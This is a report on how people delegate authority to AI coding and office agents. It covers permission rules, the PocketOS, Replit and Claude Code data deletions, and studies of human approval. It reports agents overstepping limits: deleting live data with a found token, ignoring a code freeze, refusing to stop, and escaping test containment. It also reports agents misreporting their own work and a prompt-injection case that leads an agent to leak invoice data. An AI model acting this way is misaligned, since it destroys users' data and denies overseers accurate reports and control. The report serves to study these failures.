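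Users don't always interrupt an agent to stop a dangerous action. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

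Other figures support the supervision account, which is kinder to users. Users refuse few individual prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, while a prompt may show one line of code out of context. So the same people who approve single actions do push back when the question is worth their time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so experts handed over more at a time. Between 28% and 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared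 with 15% of sessions by novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached that standard 15% of the time and novices 4%.

But a person can use the tool for months without learning the subject. Claude also judged the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

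Anthropic goes further and claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may all have contributed. That inference is reasonable, but growing complacency would also produce a smooth increase. These turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

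Anthropic's staff provide better evidence. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But they work at the company that builds the agent, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded. Anthropic also contrasts the 45-minute turns with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two measure different things. That horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability, so whether there is an overhang, and how large it is, depends on how often the delegator can tolerate a failure.

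Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, human oversight was less common on harder tasks. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Step-by-step approval gets less practical as a task grows, which may explain the drop even if users were not complacent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million in the sample, and the average is a poor guide to the few deployments where a single error would be serious.

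Experienced users seem to be watching their agents, and those who know the subject probably do it well. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users let through, and without that number nobody can tell how much of the added trust is deserved.

### Permissions broader than they look

Users' settings give more reason for concern. Claude Code runs many of its commands in a shell, a text interface that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. Users can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking permission each time. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by hand as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

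The content of these rules matters more than their number. About 5% of active users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs other programs. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start further commands, so in practice this lets the agent do nearly everything. Almost everyone who wrote a rule had therefore given the agent close to full use of the shell, and some of them probably thought they had only allowed it to run Python.

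About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trust is only one possible reason. People also get tired of answering prompts, and some employers press them to automate.

Turning off the checks can be sensible if the agent works on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, and the settings don't show how often that was the case. Anthropic also published these figures while promoting an automatic check to replace the prompts, and the figures support its case. Even so, the interpreter rules show that people can hand over far more authority than they realise. A user who believes she gave her agent a narrow permission will attribute its good behaviour to a limit that doesn't exist.

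### The failures that users miss

The study of Reddit posts by Mittal and colleagues, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, suggests that users don't notice their agents' failures in proportion to the harm they do, so experience may not correct excessive trust. The researchers read 120 posts about agent failures, then used a language model to search for kinds of failure they had missed. They sorted all the failures they found into the resulting 23 types, which form seven groups.

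| Group of failures | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Boundary failures | 15.7% | The agent takes a hard-to-reverse action without asking |
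| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent states a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | The agent marks support tickets as resolved before the customers agree |

Boundary failures, the category that directly concerns authority, include acting outside the task, acting without asking, getting around security controls, and giving too much power to other agents. The 15.7% also includes the 1.2% of cases in which the agent asked too often, so overstepping makes up about 14.5%.

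In the survey that followed, 73 experienced users each rated five of 23 types of failure on five-point scales for how serious they were and how easy to notice. The types rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would mean exactly reversed orders. Participants gave bypassing security controls an average severity of 4.24 and exposing information 4.14. They rated several boundary failures as both serious and hard to notice.

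This pattern would distort what a user learns. Suppose the email agent makes 40 small mistakes and two serious ones in a year. Its owner notices 30 of the small ones, fixes each in a minute, and misses both serious ones. In the earlier formula for expected loss, her estimate of the error rate e is somewhat too low, and her estimate of the average loss L is much too low because it leaves out the serious errors. She concludes that the agent errs fairly often but never badly, and each small mistake she fixes makes her more confident of this.

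An important weakness of this evidence is that participants estimated how noticeable a failure would be, but nobody measured whether they would notice it. Participants may also have rated some failures as serious because those failures are hard to notice, since unnoticed damage can keep growing. Either way, a link between how serious a failure is and how hard it is to notice is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on experience.

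People also forget the failures they do notice. At the start of the survey, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that qualified. Their examples covered 14 of the 23 types of failure. After participants read written scenarios, each type was familiar to at least some of them from their own experience. Of those asked about excessive flattery or apology, 81% said they had encountered it, yet nobody had named it unprompted. A user deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions usually relies on unaided memory, and may well recall fewer failures than she has seen.

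Participants who had experienced a given failure were also more willing to keep delegating, by 0.87 points, than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and they rated it 0.6 points less severe. They may have learned that the failure is manageable. One participant used version-control software to inspect and discard an agent's unwanted changes, then redid the fix by hand and rated the failure only "slightly serious". But participants may also have experienced mild cases of failures that can be severe. And people who had very bad experiences may have stopped using agents, so a survey of frequent users would miss them.

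Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting their instructions or checking more of the work by hand. Better instructions take little effort and often help, but they work only if the agent follows them, and ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common complaint on Reddit, at 13% of failures. Experiencing a failure may therefore lead people to leave an agent's authority unchanged and give it firmer instructions instead.

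The samples limit how widely these findings apply. Reddit users choose what to post, so dramatic or irritating failures are probably overrepresented and quiet ones missing, which is a particular drawback when studying what people fail to notice. Two communities supplied 57% of the posts. The classifier was right about most of the failures it flagged, but it missed roughly a third of those that human annotators found. More than three-quarters of the survey participants worked in software engineering or research, and nearly all used agents often, so the results provide little evidence about beginners who connect an agent to a bank account.

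### When people trust an agent too little

A large body of research suggests that people abandon good systems too readily. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the alternative. A few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

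This seems to contradict their own finding that people adjust their beliefs too little, but the two kinds of study measure different things. A person can lower her estimate of an AI's accuracy by only a few points and still stop using it, because she finds a machine's mistake harder to accept than her own. The setting probably matters too, since someone who has just seen a glaring error may react differently from someone recording a number after each of ten routine answers.

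The same person can trust an agent too little with one task and too much with another, because she judges it by the errors she sees. If an email agent addresses an important client by the wrong name, its owner notices at once and may stop it from drafting replies, although its drafts are nearly always good and she reads them before they go out. Meanwhile, the agent can still delete emails, and its deletions have done more harm without her knowing.

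Agents can cause under-delegation by asking too many questions. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated this among the least serious failures, at an average of 1.93 out of five. That may be why so few people complained about it on Reddit, and the low count is poor evidence that it seldom happens. Each needless question is a small burden, but a user who has to answer dozens gets little benefit from delegating.

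Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some degree, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

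An agent that asks for permission too often can also end up with too much authority. According to Anthropic, Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted automatic checks because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. An engineer who bypasses the checks to avoid trivial questions will also miss the important ones, and if nothing goes visibly wrong, the decision will look like a good one.

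## How an agent's access outgrows its task

An engineer who turns off permission checks knows he has done it, but agents also gain access that nobody decided to give them. For example, when someone connects an agent to an existing account or leaves a password in a file the agent can read, the agent can do things that nobody had considered.

### Access that nobody decided to give

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work under the user's own account, where it can open everything the user can. A finance manager may need payroll, customer contracts and the company's bank account for her job, and an agent she asks to tidy a spreadsheet can then use all three. Her employer gave her this access because it trusted her judgment and could dismiss her for abusing it, but neither reason applies to the agent.

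A credential often permits more than the task it was created for requires. An access token, for example, which a program presents instead of a password, is a string of characters that lets any program holding it do everything the token permits, even if the token's creator intended a narrower use.

Temporary permissions tend to stay in place. An agent given permission to change a database for a repair on Monday can still change it on Friday unless somebody withdraws the permission, and leaving it in place doesn't break anything. If a team grants an agent one temporary permission a week and forgets to withdraw one in five, the agent will have about ten unneeded permissions after a year.

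An agent can also pass its access to other agents when it splits up a job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that no sub-agent should receive broader authority than its subtask requires. If an agent with access to customer records and email asks a sub-agent to count last month's complaints, the sub-agent only needs to read one table. If it receives the first agent's credentials, it can also email every customer.

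Permissions that look safe separately may be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem across whole companies. For example, one agent might read salary records and another might send email to outsiders, and each could pass a security review. If the first can send text to the second, together they can leak salaries.

Sometimes an agent's permissions stay the same while its task changes. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of a skill (a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent) that inspects a software project, collects information about the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. The skill suits a user who asked for all of this, but does too much for one who only wants a local summary of risky recent changes. A company that approved the skill for the first user has therefore learned little about whether it suits the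 second.

Excess access was common before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub had more access than they needed. Some unused permissions are justified, since an engineer may need emergency access once in two years, but emergencies can hardly explain gaps this large. According to the paper, excess access persists because the people who hold it never use most of it.

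An agent may use a spare permission that a person has left unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do the job. Some agents chose the powerful tool directly, and some switched to it after a temporary failure. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* used a simulation with interchangeable tools, so the rate in a real office could be quite different. But temporary failures happen every day in real offices, and the fact that a person has never used a permission is weak evidence that an agent on the same account won't.

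### Why organisations leave access broad

Limiting permissions to what each task needs takes work. If 40 employees each start five tasks a day, and it takes ten minutes to decide which files and systems a task needs, the company would spend more than 33 hours a day on permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says that companies settled for giving access by job role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. The paper argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it. Until a company has such software, though, its agents will probably get permissions designed for people.

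Deadlines also encourage developers to give agents too much access. An agent with too little access stops halfway, and the developer has to fix the problem that afternoon, whereas nobody complains about an agent with too much access because the work gets done. Agents make this worse because their value lies in handling steps nobody planned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that this tempts developers to hand over broad tools and credentials at the start.

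Some employers also press their staff to use AI. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, and the Financial Times adds that the company tracked adoption closely. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites four people who told the Financial Times that Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Employees also said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that these engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

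Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the interruption as brief and limited to one service in one region. It told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The two sides disagree about whether to call this an AI failure, but both accounts describe an agent working with an engineer's overly broad access. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

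Nobody has shown that the 80% target caused the outage. A weekly usage target doesn't require anyone to grant broad permissions, but it gives engineers credit for using the tool and none for time spent limiting it. Some evidence suggests that Amazon's precautions lagged behind its use of AI. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for engineers in Amazon's retail business listed new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the factors in a series of outages. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was no longer in the document by the time of the meeting.

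### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the code editor Cursor, working as an AI agent and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

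The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account.

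The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, which contained the live database. Railway's system deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old.

A coding agent was able to delete PocketOS's live data, though nobody had decided that it should have that power. PocketOS had stored a token where the agent could read it. Railway let a token made for domains do everything, and it allowed instant deletion for the convenience of automated scripts. Each choice probably looked harmless by itself. A token limited to domains, or a delay before deletion, would have prevented the disaster even if the agent had behaved the same way.

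Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the explanation revealing because the agent said it had guessed and bypassed explicit rules.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation, here one with a deletion and a user asking why it happened. It could have written the same apology whether or not it described the real cause. Agents' accounts of their own actions can also be wrong. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database and told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't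 work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway.

In its reply, the model quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane says this matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, so the model had probably received the rule, but the rule didn't prevent the deletion.

### How the accounts divide the blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and he had paid for a leading model and given it explicit safety rules. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data on its platform. He wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that he had no warning of how much this one could do.

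Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes part of this. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and PocketOS had used the broadest kind. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. He also says Railway's system handled the request like one from any script with a valid token.

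Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a Railway token, but the limit he needed may not have existed. The narrower tokens restrict where a program can act. A token that manages the live website's domains needs access to the live project, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that could change a domain there but not delete a volume. The detailed permissions he mentions are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

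A later legal commentary on Mondaq blames more parties. It cites the token's excessive permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the backups kept beside the data. It also faults whoever set up Cursor for not requiring a person's approval before irreversible commands, which would make PocketOS partly responsible. Parts of the commentary are unreliable. It calls the deletion command "unauthenticated", although Crane and Railway both describe an authenticated request, and it repeats the claim that every Railway token had full permissions.

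Crane says little about the part played by his own company, PocketOS, which kept a token in a file its agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. One participant in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, thought customers would be fine if they didn't leave such tokens in stray files. That is sensible advice, but Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway was in the best position to tell him. A later part of this report covers legal liability separately.

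### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane first restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies later worked together to improve Railway's tools. The outage still lasted more than 30 hours, so counting only the final data loss would underestimate the harm.

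Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if they made it through Railway's website, but not if a program made it through the API, the interface for software. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the deletion, extended the 48 hours to the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of its tokens clearer. Crane had asked for more, including tokens limited to particular operations and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, but Abdelwahab announced neither.

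The delay seems to work, though Railway didn't explain it well. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating deletions that had already succeeded, because the volume stayed visible and the success message didn't mention the waiting period. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

Railway had a similar case eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer trying to fix a fault deleted the wrong volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made through the website. The customer blamed their own mistake, so the danger didn't depend on an AI agent. Agents make it more serious because they send such requests quickly, often for users who have never heard of the API.

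### What recurs in other deletions

Lemkin's agent on Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to his company's site, SaaStr, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customers, so an agent that could edit the test data could also delete the live data, even during a freeze.

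A developer described a third case on Reddit in September 2026. He had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to his software using copies of the files, and to leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to his live files. While clearing out an old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the file history stored on the computer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says the deletion took 103 seconds. This case is the least certain of the three because the whole account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

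| Case | What the user or the rules required | What connected the test to live data | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes during the freeze | A shared database | Lemkin recovered it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No destructive commands unless requested | A token valid for the whole account | Railway recovered it after more than 30 hours |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Leave the original files alone | Folder links to the live files | No report of a recovery |

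In all three cases, the user believed that live data was off limits, but written instructions were the only safeguard. It matters little whether the agent ignored the instructions or misunderstood the boundary. In the September case, it seems to have mistaken live files for test files, and an agent that makes that mistake can break the rule while trying to follow it.

The PocketOS agent found and used a credential that nobody had given it, while the other two agents used access they already had. A check for stray credentials would therefore have helped only PocketOS, but a real separation between test and live data would probably have prevented all three deletions. Replit adopted this separation, and its documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to a development database while the published app uses a different one.

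After a successful trial, a user can also overlook how much authority they are about to give. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the OpenClaw assistant on a test email account, and it worked correctly. After she moved it to her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued when she told it to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Even if its permissions were the same in both accounts, a mistake in the main one could do far more harm.

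### When AI companies misjudged their own test environments

AI developers made similar errors in 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, and similar findings about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tests were supposed to keep the models contained. In several cases, the testers believed they had withheld access but had accidentally left an opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed had gone unnoticed for months.

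OpenAI's models also got past a barrier that was in place, so accidental access doesn't explain every case. Some of this happened in cybersecurity tests, where finding a way into a system is part of the exercise, which makes it weak evidence of how an office agent would behave. It is better evidence that even specialists trying to contain a model can be wrong about what it can reach. An ordinary company should therefore test its agent's limits before relying on them.

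### What incident reports cannot show

One incident is enough to prove that a safeguard was missing, but working out how often agents fail also requires the number of tasks people gave them. Suppose the press reports 20 serious deletions in a year, and only one in 20 is reported, so the true total is 400. If agents carried out 100 million tasks with access to live data that year, they caused one serious deletion per 250,000 tasks. If they carried out one million, the rate was one per 2,500. Press coverage would be the same in both cases, but a delegator would have reason to set very different limits.

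Public collections of incidents don't solve this. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the event but not how many tasks agents completed safely. Its AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss but omits the later recovery. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that many more incidents were happening unseen, while Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Rose and Amazon supplied no figures, and either could be right.

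Press coverage is also a poor way to compare agents with people. The customer who deleted the wrong volume in April received one reply on a support forum, while the PocketOS deletion made international news. Hosting companies could count deletions, but they may struggle to tell which were made by agents and which by people. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's database carried a valid token, and Railway's system treated it like any other.

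## What human approval catches

The legal commentary on the PocketOS deletion faulted the company for letting its agent run irreversible commands without a person's approval. An approval prompt would have saved the database only if the person had read it, understood it and refused. In experiments from 2026, people stopped between one in seven and three in four bad actions, depending on who they were and what they saw.

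### What a reviewer has to do

To stop a bad action, a reviewer has to notice that the request is unusual, understand what it would do, judge whether that is acceptable, and be able to refuse. The chances of passing each step multiply, so a reviewer who manages each one 80% of the time will stop only about 41% of bad actions.

At PocketOS, a developer might have approved the deletion out of habit, without reading the request. He might have read it and assumed, as the agent did, that it affected only test data. He might have seen the risk but assumed the agent had checked. Or he might have had doubts but approved it anyway because a customer was waiting.

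Approval prompts are only part of how people supervise agents. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. A developer who does all of that may have good reason to approve some prompts quickly.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

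In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

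Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its automated check, a program that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

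The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is probably the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue among people supervising an agent. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click through prompts without reading them also get through more prompts, so some of the testers who saw the command late may have been careless from the start.

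Anthropic sells the automated check and published these results when it made the check the default for many customers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people protecting their own company's database have more reason to read carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was plainly dangerous, which should have made refusals more likely. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary prompts, so it is hard to tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger.

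Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

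Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that, for the main threats, the check left far less risk than the average human reviewer. But a delegator can choose a more skilled reviewer, which makes a large difference in some kinds of review.

### Errors with no warning sign

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

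The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. The time programmers spent on a task was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of that gap must be the time the repair took.

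Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so subject knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

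### Requests that look harmless

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The reviewer couldn't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

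Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55% of the forbidden actions.

People can still end up with wrong answers when they are shown everything an agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. The display listed every step the agent took, and users found the list long and repetitive. On one task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

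In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it even though the browser on the same screen showed only two. This is a small case of automation bias. The agent's log is a poor basis for review when the agent may have misreported its own work.

### Judging the action and being able to refuse

People do better when prompts describe actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the requests and allowed 94.1% of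 the necessary ones.

Not all the overreach they approved was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but many travellers would welcome. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. Reviewers have to judge whether an action is useful as well as whether anyone asked for it, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

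The experiments so far differ in how often a bad action came up:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the bad cases were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a silent defect | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Office actions that broke a restriction | Half of requests | 45% |
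| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday actions beyond the task | Seven actions in 18 | 59.6% |

People stopped the smallest share of harmful requests where those requests were rarest. Rarity may not be the reason, since the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and wording. But harmful requests are rare in most real work, and anyone who delegates expecting reviewers to catch half of them is relying on results from sessions where they were common.

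A reviewer who sees a problem must also be free to act on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. It recommends that tools let users specify whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. Otherwise, a user who refuses a deletion may soon be asked to approve another way of deleting the same data, and each refusal takes her more time than an approval.

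Employers also influence whether people refuse approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Most people who use agents review the work themselves to meet their own deadlines, so they do benefit from approving it.

### Reviewing plans instead of prompts

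Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts and 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but users could also be equally critical of each action in both cases and refuse more plans because a plan covers many actions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each action, they would object to at least one action in 39% of plans with 16 actions.

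A user may also reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design, or because it reminds her of something she left out of her request. To compare the safety of the two kinds of review, we would need to know how many harmful plans and harmful single actions users approved, which these percentages don't include. An experiment could test this by planting a harmful step in some plans, as Anthropic planted a command among prompts.

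A plan also covers only the actions anticipated when it is written. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume after running into a credential problem, so a plan written that morning probably would not have included the deletion. In the Reddit study by Mittal and colleagues, one of the most common complaints was that agents departed from instructions or plans. Yet Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on Dhanorkar's interviews, write that developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

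A sensible-looking process can also make people trust a wrong result. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues who accepted an incorrect answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Participants found the fewest errors when they used the flowchart, which emphasized the process most of the three summary displays. They were reviewing finished tasks, so the finding applies only indirectly to plans.

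Plan review is still worth having, because it lets a user correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work. But it can't replace a separate limit on irreversible actions the agent might take later.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the abilities that supervising an agent requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As they summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is going on. When the system fails, she has to take over a job she has hardly done for months.

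An AI agent can produce plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can examine them, so she may start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Her skill may also fade as she stops doing the work herself, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Developers may use her approvals to train or evaluate later models. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of them.

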